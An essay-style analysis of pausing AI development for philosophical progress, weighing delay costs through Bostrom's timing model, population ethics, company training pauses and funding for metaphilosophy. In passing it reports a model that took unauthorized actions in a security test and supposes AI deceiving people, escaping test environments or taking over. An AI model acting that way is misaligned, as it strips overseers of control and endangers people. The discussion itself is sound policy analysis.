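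If the long reflection has to happen before superintelligence is built, someone must first stop the race to build it. One participant in the discussion of Hanson's article thought this made the idea nearly irrelevant, because a process that lasts for centuries will begin only after people have dealt with AI one way or another. This is a fair reason not to treat the long reflection as a plan for the next ten years. But the idea can still give a pause a purpose, and give people a reason not to end it as soon as the technical problems look solved.

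Deciding when to end such a pause may be the hardest part. Dai would continue until humanity "can rightly justify reshaping the universe", but gives no test for when that has happened. One reader asked how anyone would know when humans were safe, suspected that the answer was "never", and concluded that the idea could not succeed. Another defended the ordinary "AI pause" because it leaves its purpose open, and pointed out that the many competing ideas for using the time all need time. Dai agreed that the simpler term remains useful where it fits.

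Another reader suggested that supporters of a pause describe the world they would pause in. They could say, for example, that the AI of 2031 is good enough to help cure cancer and raise everyone to an American middle-class standard of living, and that governments will keep paying for such uses while restricting anything more powerful. This would be a concrete answer to the complaint that a pause means stagnation. But models that can do all this might be the lopsided kind that Dai fears.

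Another proposal does not require knowing when reflection is complete. A commenter argued that careful reflection can lead the same person to different values depending on, for instance, which books they read first, so people should not pursue any result too single-mindedly. They could start with changes that almost everyone accepts, such as ending poverty, and then wait to see the results. This would bring some of the benefits early, but it offers little guidance when every option is controversial, as with whether to create digital minds.

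### Delays that companies have adopted

Actual delays have been much shorter. Nolan (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had paused training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which a model took unauthorized actions during a British government security test. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in August over similar concerns.

On November 30, Amodei announced another delay (quoted in Krym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks very substantial in a race where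 the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project's model gives a much smaller figure for the effect on the world. Lifland reports that Anthropic's postponement of one training run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

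Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before it uses a new frontier model for AI research. Amodei wants the law to require every leading company to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

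In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate delays to superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he hopes for.

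In the two-speed example, a 126-day delay would add about eight months' worth of philosophy to the original ten years. The six-week postponement would add less than a week's worth. Neither would noticeably help anyone decide whether a program can suffer, though Anthropic didn't adopt its delay for that purpose.

Amodei would let a government agency extend the waiting period substantially, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that companies can build AI safely, that its benefits are great, and that authoritarian states must not develop it first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping safety researchers, and that this would probably require an agreement with China.

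If Lifland is right, philosophers could get many extra years even if no one accepted Dai's argument, because governments would be slowing AI down for the sake of alignment. But that slowdown would end once people knew how to control superintelligence, whether or not they knew what to do with it.

The short delays could still set a precedent, as Dai hopes an early pause would. Lifland sees the 14-day wait partly as practice. But a precedent is useful only if others believe the delay was real, and one reader of Krym's post suspected that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and was moving on to the next stage of work as usual. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees could help settle such doubts. A pause of decades would need much stronger checks, covering developers in countries that do not trust one another.

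## What delay would cost

A pause of decades would also postpone whatever good superintelligence could do. Advanced AI might cure diseases and reverse aging, and many people now alive would die before the pause ended. Whether the delay is worth that loss depends on whose interests count. A person-affecting view judges a choice by how it affects people who exist now or will exist anyway. On an impersonal view, such as the total view in population ethics, it also matters whether future people exist. A thirty-year delay would be a very large loss on the person-affecting view but a very small one on the impersonal view.

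### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes the person-affecting view and objects to comparing superintelligence with Russian roulette, since that treats humanity like a healthy person with no reason to play. He compares humanity instead with a patient with severe heart disease, who might die at once from an operation but will die before long without one. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence isn't safe either.

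His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence lowered everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be 1,400 years. Launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, which means x must be below about 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

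That compares launching now with never launching. In Bostrom's next model, people can wait while researchers make AI safer. The initial risk of catastrophe is p, and it declines at a rate r. The yearly death rate is m₀ before superintelligence, which he sets at 1/40 or 2.5%, and m₁ afterwards, which is 1/1,400. The wait that maximizes life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

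Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The best wait is then eight months. At that point the risk is just under 19%, and another year of safety work would lower it by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them, or about 2% of all people, would have survived a launch. Those deaths would roughly cancel out the gain in safety, and waiting any longer would do more harm than good.

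| Initial risk | Best wait if risk falls 1% a year | If it falls 10% a year | If it falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

A long delay makes sense only when the risk is high and falls at a moderate pace during the delay. If the risk hardly falls, waiting achieves little, and if it falls quickly, a short delay is enough.

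Bostrom then varies the assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, centuries of extra life count for much less, and the best delay for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay drops back to zero. He expects safety work to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so he would move quickly to that point and then pause for months or a few years.

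The old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst-off justifies an even shorter wait. But people's opinions may not match their interests. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström gives his age as 58 and calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Thirty years at 62 million deaths a year

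About 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to about 62 million a year and 1.86 billion over thirty years. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent all these deaths and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. Each percentage point reduction in the chance of catastrophe would then save 80 million lives on average. A thirty-year delay would have to lower that chance by about 23 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses, or nearly 0.8 points for each year of delay. If the risk starts below 23%, a thirty-year delay would lose more lives than it saves even if it eliminated the risk.

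Bostrom's formula gives a much higher figure, 51%, mainly because he assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. That rate fits an average of 40 remaining years of life, but it gives a 20-year-old the same chance of dying this year as an 80-year-old. At that rate, more than half of the people alive today would die within thirty years. But the median age is a little over 30, so about half of them would still be in their early sixties or younger by then. The share who died would probably be somewhat above 23%, because the population is aging, but well below half.

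This also matters for shorter waits. The current death rate is about 0.8% a year, and using it instead of 2.5% in the same formula lengthens the eight-month wait to about eleven years.

| Assumptions | Initial risk above which a thirty-year delay that removes it pays |
|---|---|
| 62 million deaths a year, all preventable | 23% |
| 62 million deaths a year, half of them preventable | 12% |
| Bostrom's death rate, life expectancy of 1,400 years after launch | 51% |
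| Bostrom's death rate, life expectancy of 60 years after launch | 18% |

As the table shows, the answer also depends heavily on how much superintelligence would extend life. Slow clinical trials make less difference than one might expect, because they would delay new treatments by about as long whether superintelligence were launched now or in thirty years.

A medical breakthrough during the pause would make more difference. Bostrom estimates that if the rate of age-related decline were about to fall by 90%, waiting fifty years would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. One commenter in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although so much depends on it. The chance isn't negligible, because companies could keep using existing AI for medical research during a pause.

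None of these figures includes the value of better philosophy. Bostrom sets aside the moral status of digital minds, unusual decision theories and infinite ethics as "arcane", though he considers them relevant and important. The risk in his model is death, which safety research makes less likely. Once researchers know how to stop AI from killing people, the person-affecting view gives little reason to keep waiting for progress in philosophy, because a civilization could waste nine-tenths of its potential through moral error and still give everyone now alive 1,400 good years.

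Some philosophical mistakes would hurt living people directly, though. AI could manipulate them on a huge scale, and one commenter feared that the powerful would align AI to themselves and hold everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's calculations leave out fates worse than death, so they may understate the case for caution even on a person-affecting view.

### Everyone who might ever live

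In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated the loss from delay if all possible future people count. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

Still, Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what they could support, while extinction wastes all of it. If people could use the galaxies' resources for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of their value, and lowering existential risk by one percentage point would make up for that loss. His definition of existential risk includes anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, so it covers locking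 in a bad enough philosophical mistake.

On this calculation, a thirty-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by three millionths of a percentage point. When only living people are counted, the reduction has to be 23 percentage points, nearly eight million times as large. Bostrom's emphasis on safety in 2003 is consistent with his emphasis on speed in 2026, because the 2003 paper already points out that someone with a person-affecting view must weigh the danger of people dying of old age against the danger of a catastrophe.

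Ord's upper bound of millions of years, from the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, fits this arithmetic. It limits only the resources lost and leaves out the risk that civilization would not survive the wait. For illustration, if other existential risks came to 0.1% a year, they would add up to 3% over thirty years and 63% over a thousand. That is why Ord puts existential security before the long reflection.

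In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk that builds up while we wait against the one-time risk of launching advanced AI. Waiting helps as long as it raises the chance of a successful launch proportionally faster than other dangers reduce the chance of surviving until then. So even someone who cares about the whole future shouldn't wait indefinitely for perfect safety. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent.

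### Barnett's case against astronomical reasoning

Matthew Barnett (2026) argues in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* that these enormous numbers are a poor guide to policy. Experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years, and almost nobody would support a disastrous war because of its calculated benefits over the next billion years. He would judge AI by its effects on people alive today, since those are the only ones anyone can predict with much reliability.

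He also thinks an AI takeover differs from the disasters Bostrom had in mind in 2003. A large asteroid could end all intelligent life on Earth, but AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably go on to build a civilization and might settle the galaxies themselves. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement, which would be terrible for eight billion people but would not leave the universe empty. He concludes that people should weigh it against the billions of lives that AI could save or improve, and any AI powerful enough to kill everyone could also transform medicine.

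Barnett would still accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. A simple count of deaths supports both judgments. The one-year delay would lose 62 million lives and save 800 million on average, while the ten-year delay would lose 620 million and save 80 million. He doubts that real pauses would be worthwhile, because he considers the risk very low and thinks delay would do little to reduce it. Aircraft, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong.

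The commenter Denkenberger replied that replacing humans with AI would matter on an astronomical scale unless the future were worth almost exactly the same under either. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now might only delay it a little. Denkenberger accepted that humans would probably lose control eventually, but argued that even a 1% chance of keeping it would carry astronomical stakes.

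Barnett is right to ask for evidence of a lasting effect. The natural answer is lock-in, the possibility that the first decisions about digital minds or space become permanent. But someone who wants a thirty-year delay must still show that people would decide better after it, which is hard because philosophy progresses slowly.

His point about learning from use is less convincing for philosophy, because the effects of a wrong theory of suffering are less visible than a plane crash.

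### The choice between the two views

Whether possible future people count morally is itself a disputed philosophical question, and Dai argues that people can't yet answer such questions reliably. But anyone who uses this argument to defend a thirty-year pause needs to answer that question to explain why the pause is worth nearly two billion deaths.

Supporters of speed have the same difficulty. Anyone who says that living people come first takes a side in population ethics, and Barnett's idea of replacement also relies on AI minds having moral value. He thinks people who deny this are confused about consciousness, but the 2020 survey found philosophers divided on whether any future AI systems will be conscious.

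Nobody can avoid the question by suspending judgment, because AI development either continues or stops in the meantime. Delay involves irreversible losses, since 62 million people die each year. This weakens the argument that delay is more cautious because people can launch superintelligence later but may be unable to take it back.

One response to this uncertainty is to give each view some weight. If we simply multiply each view's stakes by its probability, the total view prevails even at a probability of 1%, because its stakes are so large. In the discussion, Bostrom doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but suggests it might deserve a place in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly where different moral views negotiate and the one with the largest stakes doesn't automatically prevail.

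Another commenter used Bostrom's model to show how much a compromise could change the result. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months, which gives people a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they gave up 10% of that for the sake of future generations, they could wait eleven years, by which time the risk would be about 6%. If they gave up half, the wait would be at least 28 years in every case the commenter tested.

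Critics in the same discussion thought most people do care about the future in this way. One pointed out that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens and often leave debts to later generations. Both observations seem right, and they suggest that people would make limited sacrifices for the future.

On both views, a pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.8 percentage points per year of delay and doesn't create comparable dangers. The views differ most on whether to delay AI solely for philosophy once researchers know how to control it. That delay could be extremely valuable on the total view, but on the person-affecting view its main effect would be more deaths.

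### How a pause could backfire

The calculations so far assume that a pause works as planned. Bostrom lists many ways it might not, and a critic in the discussion called that part of the paper "mostly just strawmen".

A pause could let less careful developers catch up, or push research underground or into less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could move research from companies to the military. The critic answered that these describe failed pauses, not real ones. That is true, but governments can only attempt a pause, without being sure it will succeed. Suppose a successful pause would lower the risk by 20 percentage points and a failed one would raise it by 5. The attempt would then reduce risk on average only if its chance of success was above 20%, and the deaths during the delay would still have to be weighed against that reduction.

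Some ways of slowing down avoid part of this danger. The leading company could slow down until its closest rival caught up. This needs no treaty or inspectors, but present leads last only months. An international ban with good inspections would leave fewer places for less careful developers to go. It could also last decades, as Dai's argument may require, but it would be much harder to end.

A pause could become permanent if the people in charge keep extending it. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Even without such procrastination, most of them will be neither very old nor very ill, so each new group may prefer to wait a little longer. On the total view, the risk of a permanent ban matters much more than the delay itself. A thirty-year pause with a 1% chance of becoming permanent must lower other existential risks by about one percentage point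 to break even, compared with three millionths of a point if it were certain to end.

The critic expected governments to lift a pause once the world agreed that AI was safe or worth the risk. Bostrom thinks competition would usually keep a pause from lasting forever, though perhaps not under a single international authority. Another commenter doubted that even a totalitarian regime could last very long without superintelligence. A ban that collapsed after 300 years would do almost no harm on the total view, but everyone alive today would probably die before it ended.

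Enforcement could also do harm. Barnett points out that society-wide caution usually requires coercion, and Bostrom fears that the system for enforcing a pause could make the world more totalitarian. The critic replied that governments control nuclear material and chemical weapons without global totalitarianism, and that large data centers are currently no harder to control. This is a good answer for a short pause, but over decades, as chips and algorithms improve, governments may have to monitor much smaller computers or restrict research. A government with those powers could also suppress the open debate that philosophical progress seems to need.

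Other dangers would continue during a delay. Existing AI might help terrorists make biological weapons, or contribute to a war that more advanced AI could have prevented. One commenter put the risk of nuclear war and similar disasters at perhaps 1% a year, or about 26% over thirty years, but thought humanity would recover. Recovery would greatly reduce the loss on the total view, but it would not help the people killed. Bostrom notes that even a collapse short of extinction could be devastating for people now alive.

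The critic asked why anyone should expect more advanced AI to reduce these dangers when nobody knows how to control it. Superintelligence can protect people from war and disease only if its launch goes well, so waiting gives up less of this protection when the risk from AI itself is high.

Bostrom shares Davidson's worry that pausing too early could use up public support. Warnings that governments ignore could have a similar effect if no disaster follows. The critic thought a pause in 2023 might have come too early but one in 2026 probably would not. Bostrom accepts that even unsuccessful calls for a pause might bring more money and attention to safety.

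A pause for the sake of philosophy may be especially vulnerable to this problem. After five years, safety researchers could show voters new tests and point to failures they had learned to prevent, but philosophers would probably disagree about whether their new arguments were progress.

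## Whether to fund and staff philosophy first

Putting more work into philosophy doesn't require a treaty. A foundation could hire twenty philosophers next month, and nobody would die waiting for them to finish. But those people and that money could be used elsewhere, so the case for putting philosophy first depends on how it compares with other work on AI, such as alignment.

### What one more person would add

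People who try to do as much good as possible often compare problems by importance, tractability and neglect. Importance is the good that a complete solution would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in total effort, such as doubling it, would solve. Neglect is how few people and how little money are already devoted to the problem, and the less there is of either, the larger the proportional increase from each addition. Multiplying the three gives the good that one more person would do.

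Suppose, for illustration, that ten people work on metaphilosophy and a thousand on alignment, and that the value of adding one person to a field is inversely proportional to the number already there. If the two problems are equally important and tractable, one more person does a hundred times as much good in metaphilosophy as in alignment. That advantage disappears if metaphilosophy is a hundred times less tractable, or if it is twenty times less tractable and alignment is five times as important.

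Nobody knows how tractable metaphilosophy is, but even a small chance of success may be enough to justify working on it. If there is a 5% chance that it is as tractable as alignment and a 95% chance that no amount of work will help, it is on average a twentieth as tractable. If the two problems are equally important, a newcomer still does five times as much good on average by working on metaphilosophy.

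This arithmetic supports a larger field but not necessarily putting philosophy first. Under the same assumption, people do the most good when the number working on each problem is proportional to its importance multiplied by its tractability. If that product is a tenth as large for metaphilosophy as for alignment, about 92 of the 1,010 people should work on metaphilosophy. Half of them should work on it only if the two products are equal.

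The assumption may also fail for a field this small. An eleventh researcher might do more good than the tenth did, because researchers need colleagues to criticize their ideas. Or the eleventh might do almost nothing, if the field has no promising ideas to pursue. A problem can also attract few people either because nobody has noticed it or because everyone who looked closely gave up, so the reasons people give for staying away matter as much as the number of researchers.

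### Why so few people work on it

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai described the positions of four unnamed people. Two thought the problem would turn out to be manageable, one was busy with other safety work, and one felt better suited to alignment. Being better suited to other work is a sensible reason for one person not to work on metaphilosophy, but if everyone followed it, nobody would work on the problem.

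The absence of these four is only weak evidence that metaphilosophy is intractable, because none of them said they had tried it and found it hopeless. Dai's lack of progress is somewhat stronger evidence, as is the view of the philosopher who moved into AI safety partly because he found such questions so hard.

Dai considered using his reputation in cryptography, or his own money, to attract people to the subject. He was not inclined to do either, partly because he was unsure it would achieve anything and feared attracting people who don't think well enough. He had already tried publishing a list of problems, *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* (Dai 2019), suggesting that philosophers might be staying away because they didn't know which problems they could help with. The list included how to share the benefits of AI fairly, how two AIs that merge should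 combine their preferences, and what counts as correct philosophical reasoning.

Readers disagreed about what belonged on the list. One most wanted philosophers to work out when people should be sad about an AI takeover and when they should be happy. Another had an almost entirely different list, headed by what it means for a system to have goals. A third thought questions about the nature of philosophy were closed, because no argument could ever establish one theory as correct, and warned that researchers assigned to them would only end up frustrated.

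Six years later, a few philosophers had told Dai that the list was helpful or that they would think about it, but he knew of no concrete results. Ord told him in October 2025 that 99% of academic philosophers had never heard of these problems and probably wouldn't change fields if they had. He guessed that about 50 philosophers engaged with effective altruism or AI safety, but some of them hadn't seen Dai's list and others thought they had better things to work on. They also had little evidence that AI researchers wanted such work or would use it when deciding what to release.

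Ord felt similar pressures. He was dividing his research about equally between the effects of scaling up AI and philosophical work on the long-term future. He suspected the philosophy was more important, but he could show progress on scaling more easily, and more people wanted to read about it.

The size of the field also depends on who counts as part of it. Academic philosophers already discuss many of the questions on Dai's list, though seldom with AI in mind. If a hundred of them count as working on metaphilosophy, the newcomer's advantage in the example falls from a hundredfold to about tenfold.

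### Philosophers at AI companies

*Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (Mohammad, Detrow and Yu, 2026) reported in July that a growing number of AI companies were hiring philosophers. A week earlier, the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026) quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying that the company had just hired "a whole bunch" of philosophers.

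Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* lists four philosophers at Anthropic (Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion) and five at Google DeepMind (Iason Gabriel, Adam Bales, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Arianna Manzini and Julia Haas). The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* adds Henry Shevlin at Google DeepMind, which brings the total at the two companies to ten, and there are probably more. Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026) announced that Levinstein, who was already on leave at Anthropic, would give up an associate professorship to stay there.

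According to The Week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has claimed that the company employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when it designed ChatGPT's rules. The magazine also reports suspicions of "ethics-washing", or using ethicists to make a company look responsible. David Leslie, who directs ethics research at the Alan Turing Institute, argues that philosophers at large technology companies cannot freely choose which problems to study. In *The Philosophy Job Market Deepfake*, Kagan warns that the story of a new career path for philosophers is less clear than the press suggests.

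These numbers don't measure work on metaphilosophy, because a company can hire philosophers to write rules for a chatbot without asking them what makes philosophical reasoning reliable. Forethought's *Consciousness and Competition* describes Carlsmith's job as work on the character and constitution of Claude, Anthropic's model. This work is closer to Dai's subject than most jobs are, since a constitution can influence how a model reasons about ethics. In October 2025, Dai compared alignment teams without professional philosophers to engineers building a particle collider without physicists. The comparison is less accurate now that AI companies have hired philosophers, but philosophers don't have a tested theory to offer, as physicists do.

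Outside the companies, the Center for AI Safety ran a fellowship for philosophers in 2023, but Daily Nous is unsure whether any still work there. Forethought studies several of the questions Dai raises. In its *Could AI Help Solve Philosophy*, Moorhouse and Dai discussed whether well-designed institutions could produce a good future without philosophical agreement. In another 2026 discussion, one participant said Forethought was already doing a kind of metaphilosophy, while another didn't think it was the kind Dai meant.

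### A $25,000 experiment

One attempt to fund such work directly was an essay competition on using AI to automate wisdom and philosophy, which Cotton-Barratt and the research group AI Impacts announced in April 2024. In the announcement, *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, Cotton-Barratt argued that people make better choices when they have wise advice, and that AI will automate more and more kinds of thinking. The prizes totaled $25,000, with $10,000 planned for the winner.

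According to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, the competition received 90 entries, and the judges decided to spread the prize money more evenly. They gave $7,000 to Rudolf Laine, $6,000 to Thane Ruthenis, $4,000 to Chris Leong, $3,000 to Gabriel Recchia and $500 to each of ten runners-up. Dai had planned to be a judge but withdrew because of timing.

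Laine argued that much of wisdom consists of lessons people have distilled from long experience, rather than solutions they work out on the spot. David Manley, a philosopher on the panel, objected that someone who blindly copies a harmful custom also relies on distilled experience. He thought wisdom depends more on understanding why a method deserves trust. This matters for AI because people might come to trust advice that sounds deep but nobody can explain.

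Ruthenis proposed defining philosophy as a search for ways to divide up a poorly understood subject. Bradford Saad, another philosopher, thought this covered only a narrow part of philosophy, and that Ruthenis had theorized about the discipline without showing much familiarity with it. A third judge, Linh Chi Nguyen, had reservations about such foundational work because it would take a long time to have any practical effect. Leong compared four ways of training AI to be wise, including imitating people whom developers consider wise. He later told readers of AI Impacts' announcement that he would run a related project at AI Safety Camp, a research program.

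The organizers attracted 90 entries for less than $280 each, so a modest sum can get people to think about the subject. It is less clear whether the competition brought anyone closer to a solution. The judges liked several entries mainly because they prompted further thought, and they disagreed with the winners about basic definitions. But the whole prize fund was at most a quarter of the six-figure salary a philosopher can now earn at an AI company, so the results are weak evidence of what serious funding would achieve.

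### Feedback and urgency

Connor Leahy, the entrepreneur who thought he would learn more philosophy by building a company, gave Dai a general argument for this view in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*. He said that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they keep checking them against the world. Physicists build particle accelerators to get a little more evidence, and he argued that someone who hopes to understand philosophy should expect to do something equally demanding, such as founding an institution. He thought that anyone who really solved metaphilosophy could do extraordinary things, such as developing new sciences very fast.

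When someone asked Dai for examples of philosophical competence making a difference, he found really good ones hard to think of. He named economists' influence on policy and the game theory of nuclear deterrence, which he credited with helping to prevent large-scale war so far. Nobody could test deterrence theory by fighting nuclear wars, so people had to rely on abstract reasoning. They have survived, though nobody can say how much of that was luck.

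The objection from feedback also applies to AI. If human philosophers make lasting errors because the world doesn't correct them, an AI trained on their judgments may do so for the same reason. So the objection weakens the case for funding philosophy but strengthens premise 3, which the case for delay depends on.

Leahy also called metaphilosophy "important, but not (as) urgent". In 2023 he expected people to die unless they made very rapid progress on regulation and AI safety. He argued that humanity had to survive the next five years before philosophy could determine how good the future gets, and that extra time would help philosophers too. He added that the subject had no good institutions or funding, and that it would sound absurd to a politician worried about jobs.

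Dai asked what would happen if campaigners gained time only by warning that AI might deceive people and take over. If researchers quickly solved that problem, or appeared to, governments would have no reason left to wait, and the philosophical problems would still be open. Leahy replied that even a limited delay would be worthwhile. Dai also thought that studying metaphilosophy was less likely to do harm than anything else he could work on in AI. Leahy respected this reason but disagreed about strategy.

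Urgency is a good reason not to move a skilled negotiator or alignment researcher into metaphilosophy, but a weaker reason not to move a philosopher who would otherwise write about something unrelated to AI. Dai raised this with Ord in 2025, suggesting that many people without philosophical training could study the effects of scaling, while very few trained philosophers were concerned about AI risk. But a person's training is an imperfect guide to where they are most needed. Ord replied that he had expected others to do the scaling analysis and was surprised that nobody outside the companies had.

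### A small share of a mixed portfolio

In the 2026 discussion, one participant feared that Dai would use an unsolvable problem to justify a pause. A respondent argued that most people should work on problems that look tractable, but that a few should prepare for the possibility that everyone has been judging plans by the wrong standards. The respondent asked whether even one full-time researcher would be too many.

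The critic agreed that some people should work on metaphilosophy but wanted a far narrower aim than finding a perfect standard of truth for everything. The respondent answered that if researchers narrow the aim too early, they will fall back on the same assumptions they were supposed to question. That is a real danger, but a funder can reduce it by paying for several narrow projects that start from different assumptions. One group could study why philosophers who have read the same arguments disagree, and another could test whether methods that worked on old problems work on new ones.

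Giving metaphilosophy a small share of resources would also take little from other fields. If ten of a thousand alignment researchers moved to a metaphilosophy field of ten, alignment would lose 1% of its people and metaphilosophy would double. Under the assumption used earlier, and if the two fields were equally important, the move would be worthwhile unless metaphilosophy were about 70 times less tractable than alignment. The new researchers would also produce evidence about how hard the problem is.

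### Which questions can wait

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that people leave some of philosophy's eternal questions to more capable successors and concentrate for now on making it more likely that humanity will have competent successors. He called the situation "philosophy with a deadline", a phrase that also appears in Semafor's *AI revolution boosts work for philosophers*.

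His reason is that the value of a discovery lies in having it earlier than people otherwise would. Suppose a philosopher could prove today that numbers exist, and a superintelligence would prove it in ten years anyway. The philosopher's work would let people know the answer ten years earlier, which may be worth little if nobody has to act on it in that time.

This is good advice about the existence of numbers, and perhaps about very large worlds. It is less suited to questions about manipulation or the treatment of the first digital minds, because people may have to act on those before any competent successor exists. Metaphilosophy is harder to classify because it includes an old question about the nature of philosophy, which could wait, but also the study of what would make an AI a competent successor in philosophy. Bostrom wanted people to work on making successors competent first.

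### From solving problems to showing them

Dai had often said that he wanted more philosophers working on AI alignment, but he felt bad when he heard that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to do that. In November 2025, he concluded in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai 2025) that he really wanted philosophers to work on illegible problems, meaning risks that decision-makers don't recognize or understand. Company leaders and governments are unlikely to release an AI while they can see a serious unsolved problem, but they may release it despite a problem they can't see. If so, solving the visible problems brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the hidden ones.

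Suppose leaders will release a powerful AI as soon as researchers have solved every problem the leaders can see. The leaders can see one problem that needs five years of work, but not another that needs eight. They release the AI after five years, which is three years too early. If extra researchers solve the first problem in four years, the leaders release the AI four years too early. If someone instead persuades the leaders that the second problem is real, they wait until year eight. This is why Dai considers making a problem legible almost as good as solving it.

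He thinks it is also better than attacking an illegible problem directly. Researchers probably won't solve such a problem while few people understand it, and if they did, companies might not use the solution. In the discussion of *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he told a reader that attacking the philosophical problems directly was very hard and probably not the best use of philosophers' time. The philosopher who had moved into AI safety agreed that explaining the problems was valuable, but he expected it to help mainly by leading people to ask future AIs to solve them, not by getting anyone to slow down.

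Many readers doubted that leaders would wait even for problems they could see. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If competition makes leaders release the AI in the example after three years whether or not the visible problem is solved, faster work on that problem doesn't make the release any earlier, and it helps if researchers finish before then.

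Dai answered a similar objection by limiting his claim to problems that are likely to delay a release. His examples include models that help terrorists build biological weapons. This makes the argument more plausible but narrower. If a company would release a model without solving some alignment problem, solving it doesn't bring the release forward. Anthropic's pauses of a few weeks in 2026 suggest that visible problems can delay a company, though not necessarily until it has solved them.

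Others questioned whether the two kinds of work are separate. Dai reports a counterargument from Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback. Researchers may need to solve a visible problem to gain the knowledge that a hidden one requires, so learning to align today's models may be a necessary step toward aligning much stronger ones. Another reader thought many safety researchers expect today's hidden risks to become obvious as AI improves. On that view, researchers should prepare solutions in advance instead of spending time on persuasion. The danger seems likely to become obvious when an AI keeps breaking out of its test environment, but less likely when an AI has a wrong theory of suffering, which need not cause any visible accident.

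Dai soon had his own doubts about persuasion. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (Dai 2025), he listed the risks he had tried to explain over the years, from flaws in decision theory to the corrupting effects of power. He felt somewhat hopeless about getting all of them across to decision-makers. An alternative was to convince decision-makers that there are probably important problems they can't see, so that they don't treat a list of solved problems as proof of safety.

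A leader could reasonably ask how many unseen problems there are. Software engineers sometimes estimate the number of faults in a program by having two people look for them separately. If one finds 20, the other finds 15 and only five are on both lists, a standard estimate is 20 × 15 / 5 = 60 faults in total, half of which neither person has found. The small overlap between Dai's 2019 list and his reader's might also suggest that many problems are missing from both, but it can't be used to calculate a number because the two men were choosing priorities, not searching the same material for problems. Leaders would also need some way to decide when they had looked hard enough, or the warning about unseen problems would apply forever.

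### If no pause comes

Some of these options are useful mainly if there is a long pause in AI development. Dai estimates that metaphilosophy may take decades to solve, and Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI will take over AI research in 2027 if nobody slows development. A student who starts a philosophy doctorate in 2027 would probably finish after 2030, so without a pause most of the work would fall to people who are already trained.

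| Work | If a long pause comes | If no pause comes | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
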